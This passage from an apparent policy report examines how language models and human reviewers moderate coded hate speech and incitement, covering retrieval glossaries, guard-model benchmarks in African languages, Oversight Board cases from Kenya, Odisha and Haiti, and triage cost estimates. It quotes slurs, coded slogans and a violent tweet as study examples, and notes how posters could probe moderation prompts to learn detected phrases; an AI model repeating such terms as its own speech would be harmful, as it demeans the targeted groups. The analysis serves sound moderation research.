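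The test also favours search, because Cui and colleagues kept a term only if a model could find its harmful sense on the first page of Google results. A code that people pass on in voice messages would not meet that condition, and searching for it would probably find nothing. A language model wrote the example sentences, so they may be clearer than real posts.

The label scores understate how much search improved the model's explanations. One sentence used a Chinese phrase that literally means "ice deep underground" but sounds like the word for "mentally ill". Without search, the trained model flagged the sentence but explained it as a jibe about someone's cold personality, which would have misled a reviewer who relied on the explanation.

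*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) tests a hate speech detection system that is closer to what a platform might build. The system uses new glossaries of derogatory terms in English, French and Greek. When software finds a listed term in a post, a model reads the glossary entry, which covers harmless senses too, and decides which sense the writer meant. The Greek word for "sister", for example, is also a slur for gay men. The same model also checks the post for hate speech without the glossary, using a separate prompt, and the system flags the post if either check finds hate speech. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on 1,600 tweets labelled by people from organisations working on hate speech and online safety.

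| Language | Claude Sonnet 3.7 alone | With glossary | Small Llama-based model alone | With glossary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84 | 90 | 82 | 82 |
| French | 91 | 93 | 67 | 81 |
| Greek | 81 | 83 | 80 | 84 |

The glossary helped in five of the six comparisons, mostly by reducing misses. In Greek, the small model's recall rose from 75% to 86%, while its precision fell from 85% to 82%. Some increase in recall was almost inevitable, because the glossary was a second check that could add flags but not remove them. On its own, the glossary check found only about three in ten hateful tweets, because most contained no listed term.

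Definitions are less useful when a word's meaning depends on the speaker. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 English posts containing reclaimed slurs. Members of the targeted groups had labelled the posts. The test concerns hate speech, but the difficulty resembles that of *Dubul' ibhunu*, which an outsider may take for a threat and the singers may not.

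Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt raised the scores of four systems and lowered those of two. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, could not use the definitions. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google that scores text against a written policy, gained the most overall. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after Chance and Chang added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is allowed. But the sentence lowered the scores it gave to both derogatory and reclaimed posts, so the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two uses apart.

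The models also repeated the definitions in their explanations. "Reclamatory", a word from the longer prompt, became the most prominent term when they explained why the n-word was derogatory. An explanation that repeats a definition is therefore weak evidence that the model has applied it to the post. Chance and Chang did not test retrieval, which they note may lead to different behaviour, but they interpret their results as suggesting that the problem lies in supplying definitions at all, not only in the wording of their prompt.

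Willats and colleagues tested whether an operator can change a moderation system's rules by editing its policy. They work for Contextual AI, which makes the system. They added Trump voters, furries (fans of animal characters with human traits) and homeless people to the policy's protected groups. Without retraining, the system detected hate against all three with an F1 of 0.97 on short, clearly worded English sentences that attack or mention a group. A Kenyan operator could in principle protect party supporters the same way in the weeks around an election.

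The edits had side effects, however. When the researchers removed furries from the list, the share of attacks on Trump voters that the system caught fell from 94% to 86%. Removing homeless people lowered it to 85%. Neither edit concerned Trump voters, and the researchers suspect that overlapping wording in the policy caused the drops. An operator who changes one line therefore has to test the rest of the policy again. The study does not show how much retrieval contributed, because Willats and colleagues did not run the same model with the whole policy in its prompt.

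### A store written by Bangladeshi minorities

In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked members of two Bangladeshi minorities to write the missing context. They invited 11 Hindus and 11 Chakma, an Indigenous people who live mostly in the Chittagong Hill Tracts, to private groups on Facebook and WhatsApp. For a month in late 2024, the participants shared posts that hurt them but that the Bengali Muslim majority tends to see as harmless. They explained why the posts hurt, drawing on scripture, documents about Indigenous rights and their own lives. The Hindu group produced 53 examples with explanations and the Chakma group 79, for a total of 132.

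The researchers put these into a store and connected it to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The software cut the text into passages, found the two closest to each post and gave them to the model. In five prompts, the researchers asked the model to act as a teacher, mediator, judge, representative or protector. It replied in Bengali with feedback for the writer, such as gentler wording.

Das and colleagues study what they call insensitive speech, which dismisses or misrepresents a minority without open hostility. It is milder than hate speech, and most of it is far from incitement.

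The store helped most clearly with a post mocking people who wanted the army to leave the hills, where the Chakma have lived under a heavy military presence. GPT-4 alone identified nothing hurtful in the post. With the store, its output described the post as possibly condescending and suggested an invitation to talk instead. A Chakma community expert judged the second answer more accurate. That answer is useful for suggesting politer wording, but it would be dangerous to use it as a reason for removing the post, which states a political opinion about the army.

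The store did not help with everything. One screenshot combined an offensive name for Indigenous people with obscene abuse of Indigenous women, and the model commented only on the name, with or without the store.

Another post shows how the store can direct a model's attention. The writer made fun of Muslims who were guarding Hindu temples and offered to come if anyone needed idols broken. In Bangladesh, where mobs have attacked Hindu communities, that offer could be a veiled threat. The store included a participant's explanation of why Hindus use idols in worship. Acting as a mediator, the system with the store replied that the post showed disrespect for the faith and should be reworded to promote mutual respect, but it did not mention the offer to break idols.

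Das and colleagues did not measure whether the store made verdicts more accurate. They used a statistical test to show that GPT-4's answers differed with and without the store, but the answers could have differed by being worse. Two experts, one from each community, compared answers to ten posts. Fifteen other people chose the most useful answer from the five roles, but did not compare answers with and without the store.

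The test was also easier than real moderation. The test examples came from the same collection that filled the store, so the search could return the explanation written for the post being judged. Because participants had found every example hurtful, the results don't show how often the system would object to harmless posts.

### Written policies in African languages

Even when a search finds the right note, the model can misapply it, especially if the post or the note is in a language the model reads poorly. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply a policy they are given in ten African languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Zulu. Each test item contains a policy and a dialogue between a user and a chatbot, and the model has to decide whether the chatbot followed the policy.

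The researchers started with questions that 155 experts in six African countries, including teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written to provoke bad answers from chatbots. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules suited to the country and subject. Two other models then wrote two dialogues, one in which the chatbot follows the rules and one in which it breaks at least one. Google Translate translated the rules and dialogues into the African languages.

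The researchers ran each model in three settings and scored it by F1, out of 100. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models are versions of OpenAI's general model, gpt-oss, tuned to judge text against whatever policy the operator supplies.

| Model | English dialogue, English policy | African-language dialogue, English policy | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
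| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 98 | 81 | 75 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 94 | 80 | 65 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98 | 83 | 81 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50 | 45 | 38 |

About half the dialogues should break the policy, so a model that flagged all of them would score about 67. The 120B safeguard model scored well below that when the policy was in the African language. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that its safety tuning had tied it too closely to English patterns. That can't be the whole explanation, because the untuned 120B model also did much worse than the untuned 20B model.

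All six models in the table did better when the policy stayed in English. A platform using similar models might therefore keep its rules and glossary notes in English even for Swahili posts, or supply both languages. But the comparison isn't quite fair to local languages, because the translated policies were often poor. An automatic check gave the Igbo policies an average of 43 out of 100, against 92 for the Igbo dialogues. The researchers discarded pairs in which either part scored 70 or less, which left 98 of 388 Igbo pairs. A policy written in Igbo by an Igbo speaker might work better.

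Four native speakers, one each for Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba, checked only 20 translated pairs each, and the researchers used their judgements to set the cut-off for all ten languages.

The errors also varied by language. When everything was translated, models misjudged 24% of the Swahili dialogues and 44% of those in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. The benchmark does not include Amharic, Oromo or Tigrinya.

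These scores are weak evidence of how well models would judge political posts. The models judged a chatbot's manners towards a user by rules that spelled out what it had to do. A post like "It is time to finish the *Woyane*" comes with no rules that explain its meaning. The benchmark doesn't measure hate speech by users or incitement, and it doesn't test retrieval, because the researchers always supplied the right policy. The drop of 12 to 14 points for the two safeguard models when only the dialogue changed language still matters, because a platform would face it even if its search always found the right policy.

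### New codes and old entries

A glossary of coded terms lags behind their use. Meta listed *tugeges* 17 months after the election that made it popular, and moderators covering Ethiopia waited months for decisions on the new terms they reported.

Recent posts could supply the missing context before anyone writes an entry. Ten examples doubled the share of correct definitions in the Incels test, though the description of the forum also helped. When a post contains an unfamiliar word, a platform could give the model other posts from the same region that used the word that week. But an organised group could flood the platform with misleading examples. Chala's interviewees in Ethiopia described rival groups that already report each other's posts in bulk, and planting a false meaning for an opponent's slogan would take little more effort.

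Another approach is to teach a model how codes work instead of what each one means. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) sorted disguised expressions by how writers encode them and put this list into a model's prompt. They tested it on 2,000 hand-labelled posts from TikTok and Bluesky, comparing it with four older classifications and with a prompt that had no classification. They concluded that such a list gives models a stable basis for spotting codes that are still emerging. The test covered coded language in general, not hate speech or incitement. The list might help a model identify "removing the spots" as a possible metaphor, but it would not supply the fact that people in the Rift Valley used the phrase as they drove out their neighbours in 2007.

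Outdated entries are harder to notice than missing ones, because a search returns them as readily as current ones. Rulings have the same problem. A store of South African judgments might return Judge Lamont's 2011 finding that "Shoot the Boer" is hate speech. Its text doesn't show that AfriForum gave up the court order a year later, or that five appeal judges reached a different result in 2024. Somebody has to record, next to each document, when it applied and what has replaced it.

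The store should keep earlier versions of its entries with their dates, because a moderator reviewing a post from 2022 needs to know what *tugeges* meant that year. It should also match entries to the date of the post, which a search by similarity alone does not do.

### Who writes the entries

The people who compile a store decide much of what a model will label as offensive, and their choices differ. Liartis and colleagues took their terms from Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers. Claude drafted the descriptions, and two lawyers checked all 288 Greek entries but only a tenth of the roughly 5,500 in English and French. They were satisfied with over 90% of the sample. A store built this way would contain little for a language that few volunteers write about.

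Cui and colleagues took the context from the first page of search results, which favours whatever is most prominent online. A state's laws also affected what they counted as an error. In one case the model correctly understood "calcium tablets" as a code for gay films and judged the sentence safe, but the researchers marked this as a mistake because distributing such films is illegal in China. Two of them work for China's national computer emergency response centre. A government in Africa could likewise give a platform its own glossary, and the model would apply it as readily as one from a human rights group.

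Platforms have usually written their own slur lists and kept them private. In an earlier decision on South African slurs, the Oversight Board pressed Meta to explain how it enforced its list in different markets and why the list was confidential. Secrecy makes it harder for speakers to avoid listed words, but it also kept Kenyans from seeing and disputing Meta's definition of *tugeges*.

A mixed group such as the National Coalition on Freedom of Expression and Content Moderation (FeCoMo) could write the entries for Kenya. FeCoMo brings together people from technology companies, civil society, the media, universities and government, and it sent the Oversight Board a comment on the *tugeges* case. In the Board's *The Most Important Thing*, an interview four months after the decision, FeCoMo's lead coordinator, Rachel Olpengs, said the case mattered because it went beyond the word alone. Because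 FeCoMo includes people from government, it would still need a way to record dissent when an entry concerned an opposition slogan.

### When the documents disagree

A fuller store of context on *tugeges* would have contained several answers about what the word means. Meta's teams had recorded it as an ethnic slur, while Kenya's cohesion commission had declined to ban it but later called it dehumanising. The Legal Journal on Technology's *TLJTs Response to Meta Oversight Board* (2025), a public comment on the case, called Meta's definition an extreme misinterpretation and contrasted it with what it took to be the commission's view, that the word is more of a political label for blind followers. The date on which Meta dropped the word is also uncertain. The Oversight Board's full decision gives July 2025, but its summary, *Excessive Ban Suppressed Kenyan Political Speech*, gives June.

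Retrieving more documents can settle a conflict over a date, because one of the two documents is wrong, but it can't settle whether a word demeans Kikuyu people when some Kenyans hear an ethnic insult and others hear a joke about politics. A model that receives only the closest passage will present one side's reading as the meaning. If it receives all of them, it still needs a rule for choosing, such as that a court outranks a commission, or that the group a word may insult has the final say. Under those two rules, the same South African documents could lead to opposite verdicts on *Dubul' ibhunu*.

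Sources within one community can also disagree. A Hindu expert who reviewed Mod-Guide's answers found that the system with the store explained idol worship better than GPT-4 alone. But it cited a verse in its literal sense, and Hindu traditions differ on whether to use idols.

The written policy could require a model to report such conflicts instead of resolving them. The model would return "disputed", quote the competing entries with their authors and dates, and send the post to a human reviewer. None of the tests described here scored a model on recognising disputes, although that may be the most useful thing retrieval could do for coded political speech. The reviewer would also need facts that no glossary holds, such as who wrote the post and what had happened in the town that day.

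## Whether incitement can be judged from the post alone

Under the Rabat Plan, speech is a crime only if it meets all six parts of the test, and the wording of a post gives good evidence on just one of them. A platform doesn't have to prove a crime before it removes a post, but a reviewer judging whether a coded slogan is dangerous needs much the same facts as a judge. Some of those facts are in the platform's own records, and others can be found only in the town where people are reading the post.

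### Where the evidence for each factor lies

The content and form of the speech are in the post. A model may need a glossary entry to understand them, but it doesn't need information about current events. Models can still disagree about plain phrases. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content? (2026)* includes a post that said "Kill it with fire!" about a government. Google's Gemma 4 labelled it safe, as hyperbole about an institution, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 labelled it a threat, citing incitement to violence. Which label was right depends partly on the writer's situation, such as whether they were complaining about taxes or standing outside a ministry with petrol.

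The platform's records contain most of the evidence of a post's extent. The company can count views and shares, see how often the same video has appeared, and tell a public page from a closed group, which is more than most courts could establish. But the UN human rights office's *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022) also includes whether the audience had the means to act, and view counts don't show whether viewers have weapons. The records also leave out a slogan's use at rallies and on other companies' apps.

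A platform knows only part of a speaker's standing. It knows how many followers an account has, but a militia commander with 300 followers may have more authority over them than a film star has over three million. Meta does not directly use the speaker's identity to judge veiled threats, so it may not use even the information it has.

*xList-Hate* (2026), which turns hate speech detection into a checklist of questions, notes that intent is rarely observable directly. Practical definitions therefore depend on whether a reader would reasonably take the text to endorse hostility. An account's earlier posts can help a moderator judge intent, as can its reply when a follower asks what it meant. Moderators can't hear a poster explain a post under oath, as South African judges could with Malema and his song.

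Almost all of the context is outside the platform. Software may detect a sudden surge in posts from a town, but somebody has to read the local news or make a phone call to learn why. Judging speech under the one-pager involves considering the situation when it was made and shared, so an old song needs a new judgement when people start sharing it again.

Likelihood of harm is the hardest to establish, because it depends on whether there is a crowd, whether the target is within reach and whether the police would step in. A platform's best evidence is in replies like those that urged people to act quickly under the posts about Meareg Amare. Such replies appear only after people have seen the post.

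UNHCR's *Hate speech severity assessment*, a scale the UN refugee agency derived from the six-factor Rabat test, advises that assessors need a deep understanding of the local language, culture and politics. Explicit calls to violence are easier to judge. Tonneau and colleagues found one tweet, still online after five months, that called Muslims pigs and told readers to hunt them. A platform can remove that tweet on its words alone, because its rules do not require all six factors.

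### One slogan from three accounts

Suppose a militia in a town forced minority families off a bridge to their deaths forty years ago, and everyone there knows the story. One week, three accounts post "The bridge is still there."

| Factor | Historian | Party leader | Militia account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and form | The same sentence | The same sentence | The same sentence |
| Extent | 4,000 followers | Two million followers | 300 followers |
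| Speaker | Respected, but commands nobody | Many supporters, some of whom have fought rivals | A local commander, whom the account does not name |
| Intent | To remember the dead, judging by her earlier posts | Disputed; he says the country can still cross to a better government | Unstated |
| Context | The anniversary of the killings | An election campaign | The evening before a march through the minority's quarter |
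| Likelihood of harm | Very low | Uncertain | High |

A model that receives only the sentence has to label all three posts the same way. If the label is "safe", the militia's post stays up, and if it is "threat", the historian's post comes down. Changing the cut-off or improving the training won't fix this, and a human reviewer who sees only the sentence has the same problem.

The platform's records are only partly helpful. The historian's earlier posts clear her, but follower counts make the leader's post look the most serious and the militia's the least. The militia has only 300 followers, which is a small audience for a post but not a small number of people at a march. To single out the militia's post, the reviewer needs to know the route of the march, which the organisers may have given to the police and never put online.

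The leader's post is hard to judge even for a reviewer who has every fact in the table. His supporters could read it as a promise and the minority as a threat of massacre, much as Nigerians disagreed about Buhari's phrase "language they understand". If the militia reposts his sentence that evening, it becomes dangerous even though the wording is the same.

### A stone-throwing video from Odisha

Meta faced a case like this in India. On 12 April 2023 a procession for the Hindu festival of Hanuman Jayanti passed through Sambalpur, a town in Odisha. A video shows marchers with saffron flags, which people associate with Hindu nationalism, chanting "Jai Shri Ram" ("Hail Lord Ram"). The phrase is devotional, but some groups also use it to intimidate Muslims. Someone on a balcony throws a stone at the marchers. The crowd throws stones back and shouts words that mean "run" and "hit". During the violence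 in the town, rioters reportedly burned shops and one person died. The state government imposed a curfew and cut off the internet.

The next day a Facebook user posted the video with the one-word caption "Sambalpur". About 2,000 people saw it, and nobody shared or reported it. On 16 April the Odisha police asked Meta to remove another copy, whose caption was meant to raise awareness. After consulting its local policy and safety teams and the local news, Meta added the video on 17 April to a matching bank, a store of banned material that software uses to find copies. The software removed the "Sambalpur" post the same day. It was set to remove every copy worldwide, including those in news reports and in posts condemning the violence. Meta gave no strikes to the users who posted these copies, because some of them had not broken the written rule.

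The Oversight Board's *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2023) upheld the removal of a video of a procession, but the members disagreed about the reasons. The majority called the post a credible call for violence because of the continuing unrest, the nature of the procession, the shouts in the video and the spread of similar posts, some of which seemed to be coordinated. The post itself had reached few people, but one local news video that blamed Muslims appeared on Facebook at least 34 times within 72 hours. Of the majority's grounds, only the shouts and the procession appear in the post.

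The minority found no sign that the user endorsed the shouts. It called the video "depicted incitement", a record of other people inciting violence, which someone might share to report or condemn the incitement. In its view, a platform may remove such a record if the person posting it clearly means to incite. It would also allow removal if nothing in the post suggests reporting or condemnation and there is evidence that people are sharing similar posts to incite violence or that violence results. The minority thought the "Sambalpur" post met this second test, so it also agreed to the removal.

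Under the minority's test, a journalist could normally post the video with a caption explaining it. The majority accepted that Meta could ignore captions during the crisis because it had to act quickly on many copies. But it said the measure should end when the danger does, and it would welcome restricting the measure to the areas at risk. The minority thought that removing every copy, even temporarily, deprives vulnerable people of news they need and gives governments a way to hide violence.

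The minority has the stronger argument on worldwide removal. Meta feared that clashes in one place could set off clashes elsewhere in India, which is a reason to hide the video in India but not in Canada. The Board's decision contains no evidence that the removals prevented any violence. Sambalpur had no internet until 23 April, so on 17 April Meta was mainly protecting people elsewhere, or people in the town after the connection came back. Meta declined to give the Board the police request, so outsiders can't check how much the police influenced Meta's decision.

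The majority's case on the single post is stronger than it looks, because shouts of "hit" mean something different while people are still hitting each other. But it requires treating one user's neutral caption as a call for violence based on what other users were doing.

### How the right answer changes within days

On 13 April the video could warn people about violence near them. Meta argued that by 17 April it had lost most of its value as a warning, while the danger of retaliation remained. Once the town was calm, the video would be evidence for reporters and courts. Meta told the Board that it had set no time limit on the removals and had no plans to undo them.

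In a case from Haiti, the Oversight Board accepted that a delay can change whether a post should be removed. A video showed people entering a police station, trying to break into the cell of an alleged gang member and threatening him. The Board found that the video broke Meta's rule on violence and incitement. But Meta took nearly three weeks to remove it, and the majority held that by then the risk had fallen enough for the video to stay up as newsworthy. On that reasoning, Meta should have removed the video sooner but was wrong to remove it when it did.

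A judgment about whether coded speech is incitement therefore needs to record the date and place it applies to. Otherwise a matching bank, which finds copies of content already judged to break the rules, keeps removing a video long after the riot it was linked to. Training data have the same weakness. If an annotator labels "The bridge is still there" as incitement on the eve of a march, a model trained on that label may flag a historian's post that quotes the sentence a year later.

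The opposite mistake, leaving up a post that has become incitement since it was reviewed, is easier to overlook. A reviewer might correctly clear a post on Monday, and a militia might announce a march on Thursday. A system that checks each post only once, when it appears, would miss the change. To catch such posts, a platform would have to search its old decisions whenever conditions in a town get worse, starting with the posts that reviewers had found doubtful.

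Appeals have a similar problem because a post may become more or less dangerous between its removal and the appeal. In a fair appeal, the reviewer has to decide both whether the removal was right at the time and whether the post can return now.

### What triage could catch

No company can call someone local about every post, so human moderators can judge only the posts that software sends them. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this triage for hate speech, using their sample of tweets from one day in 2022. They ranked tweets by hate score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Simulated moderators reviewed the highest-ranked tweets first. Each moderator read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators read each tweet, so 1,000 moderators could review about 267,000 tweets a day.

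About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of hate scores, but that is still a lot to read. The study's totals imply some 98 million original tweets a day in its eight languages, so the top 3.2% would be about three million tweets a day, and roughly one in 28 of those would be hateful.

The team estimated current staffing from the number of moderators that X reported for late 2023, assuming that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. That many people would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate, measured by engagement, in the six languages for which X gave numbers. The reductions were meaningful in English, French and German and close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators were enough for a high level of protection in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many because there are far more Arabic tweets and the classifier ranks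 them less well.

The table shows what larger teams would cost across all eight languages, as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators to avoid 80% of exposure | Share of revenue | Moderators to review 80% of hateful tweets | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 4.0% | 13,327 | 8.3% |
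| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% | 8,885 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% | 4,442 | 2.8% |

The first row is the main estimate, and 7.9% of revenue comes to about $400 million a year. Tonneau and colleagues compare this with the largest fines regulators can impose, 10% of global turnover in Britain and 6% in the European Union. They conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. Twitter did remove scam tweets, which were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, but the study found no clear difference between hateful and neutral tweets.

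The estimate is high because few platforms have three people read every tweet, but low because it covers only wages and leaves out managers, training and software. It also assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read and that the platform removes it before more people see it.

### What does not carry over to incitement in Africa

None of the eight languages is from sub-Saharan Africa, and the simulation leaves out the study's English tweets from Kenya and Nigeria. Classifiers might rank posts in Swahili and Amharic as poorly as they rank posts in Arabic, but Twitter carries far fewer posts in those two languages, so a platform might need fewer people than the Arabic figure suggests. The data also cover only text from one platform on a single day, whereas much incitement spreads as video and during crises.

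A moderator who reads 100 tweets an hour has 36 seconds for each. That may be enough to recognise an ethnic insult, but not to find out whether a march is planned. If one tweet in twenty needed ten minutes of checking, the average time per tweet would rise to 64 seconds and the platform would need nearly 80% more moderators.

The ranking formula is a poor fit for incitement. Suppose the classifier gives the bridge slogan a hate score of 0.2 on all three accounts, because the words are the same. In the first ten minutes, the leader's post gets 5,000 reactions, the historian's 20 and the militia's three. Using natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.70 for the leader, 0.61 for the historian and 0.28 for the militia, so the militia's post, the most dangerous of the three, ranks last. A post with no early reactions scores zero whatever it contains, and 67% of the hateful tweets in the study had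 none.

This makes sense if the aim is to reduce how much hate people see, since 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the engagement. But incitement can work on a small audience, so the relevant columns of the table are those for reviewing 80% of hateful tweets, which costs about twice as much.

### Objections to leaving the decision to people

Human review can be slow. Meta removed the Sambalpur video four days after it was posted and the Haitian video after almost three weeks. In a misinformation case, Meta's software queued a manipulated protest video for fact-checkers, who never reached it because there were too many posts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. In the Sambalpur case, though, Meta acted about a day after the police complained, and software then removed the copies. The longer delay was in finding out about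 the video. A platform could shorten that delay by having people watch the news in places where an election or a procession is due. Matching software can't help with a slogan that each user writes differently.

People also make mistakes, even about explicit violence. Tonneau and colleagues asked two annotators whether each hateful tweet was violent. The annotators' agreement score, which corrects for chance agreement as AfriHate's does, averaged 0.67 across the eight languages but was only about 0.48 in both the Kenyan and Nigerian samples, which each had just over 100 hateful tweets.

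More time does not remove the disagreement. In October 2020 a user in a Facebook group for Indian Muslims posted a meme of a television character holding a sheathed sword. Facebook removed it as a veiled threat, and a majority of the Oversight Board thought it should go back up. One advantage of human reviewers in such a case is that they can record why they disagreed.

The most serious objection is that coded posts may never reach a reviewer. The simulation ranked tweets in all eight languages with Perspective, Google's abuse scorer. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) tested Perspective on 7,665 hateful sentences that named a group with a slur, with its ordinary name or with a dogwhistle, a coded term that only insiders understand. The researchers suggest that Perspective does not recognise whom the dogwhistles refer to. Other tools have the same weakness:

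- AutoMod, the filter on the streaming site Twitch, caught 22% of hateful messages overall but only 6% and 7% in two collections of implicit hate, according to *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025).
- Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five missed too much implicit hate speech that used coded messages, though those from OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better.

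These tests concern hate speech, and the tools are older than today's language models, which might rank coded posts higher. Accuracy scores would not necessarily show whether they do. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) points out that a model with good scores may still behave badly once a platform uses its output to allow, flag or remove posts, or to send them to a reviewer with limited time.

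A platform can rely less on scores by choosing some posts for review in other ways. In the week of a march, reviewers could read a random sample of posts from the town, along with everything that local organisations report. Hate is so rare in ordinary traffic that random sampling would be worthwhile in only a few places at a time.

### Labels, reduced reach and prompts

A platform that is unsure about a post can take measures short of removal. The minority in the Odisha case cited a UN expert's list of such measures, which includes warning labels, reduced amplification and blocking a post in one area. Meta told the Oversight Board that no lesser measure than removal could deal with the danger in Odisha, and the minority wanted the company to demonstrate this publicly.

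Labels keep the post available. In 2022 Meta left up a video of Armenian prisoners of war as newsworthy and put a warning screen on it, which the Oversight Board approved, though the warning was about disturbing images rather than incitement. A label on coded speech could explain to outsiders that a slogan refers to a massacre, for instance. This would help people who come across the historian's post or the leader's. It would not affect the militia's followers, who already know the history, and a label on a party leader's slogan would look like a verdict on his campaign.

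Reducing a post's reach is better suited to the hours before human review because the platform can easily undo it. But the author may not notice, and so may never appeal. Twitter's rules allowed it to make hateful tweets less visible, but Tonneau and colleagues found no evidence that it limited the reach of violent ones. They could not see view counts, so they can't tell whether Twitter rarely used the measure or used it without effect. Reducing reach also only keeps a post from strangers who would see it through software recommendations. Blocking a post in one area stops local people from seeing it, but it also takes news away from those who need it most.

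Platforms can also prompt authors to reconsider a post before publishing it, as the Oversight Board suggested to Meta after the *tugeges* case. Of these measures, a prompt does the least harm when the software is wrong, since the author only has to click once more. It would suit someone like Senator Linturi, who said he had not realised what his words might mean. But the software has to recognise the code first, and a speaker who wants to evade moderation can use the prompts to learn which phrases it detects.

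A platform could reduce the reach of the party leader's slogan on the night before the march and have a person review it the same evening. It should remove the militia's post, because the people who will read it already follow the account, know what happened on the bridge, and will be marching in the morning.
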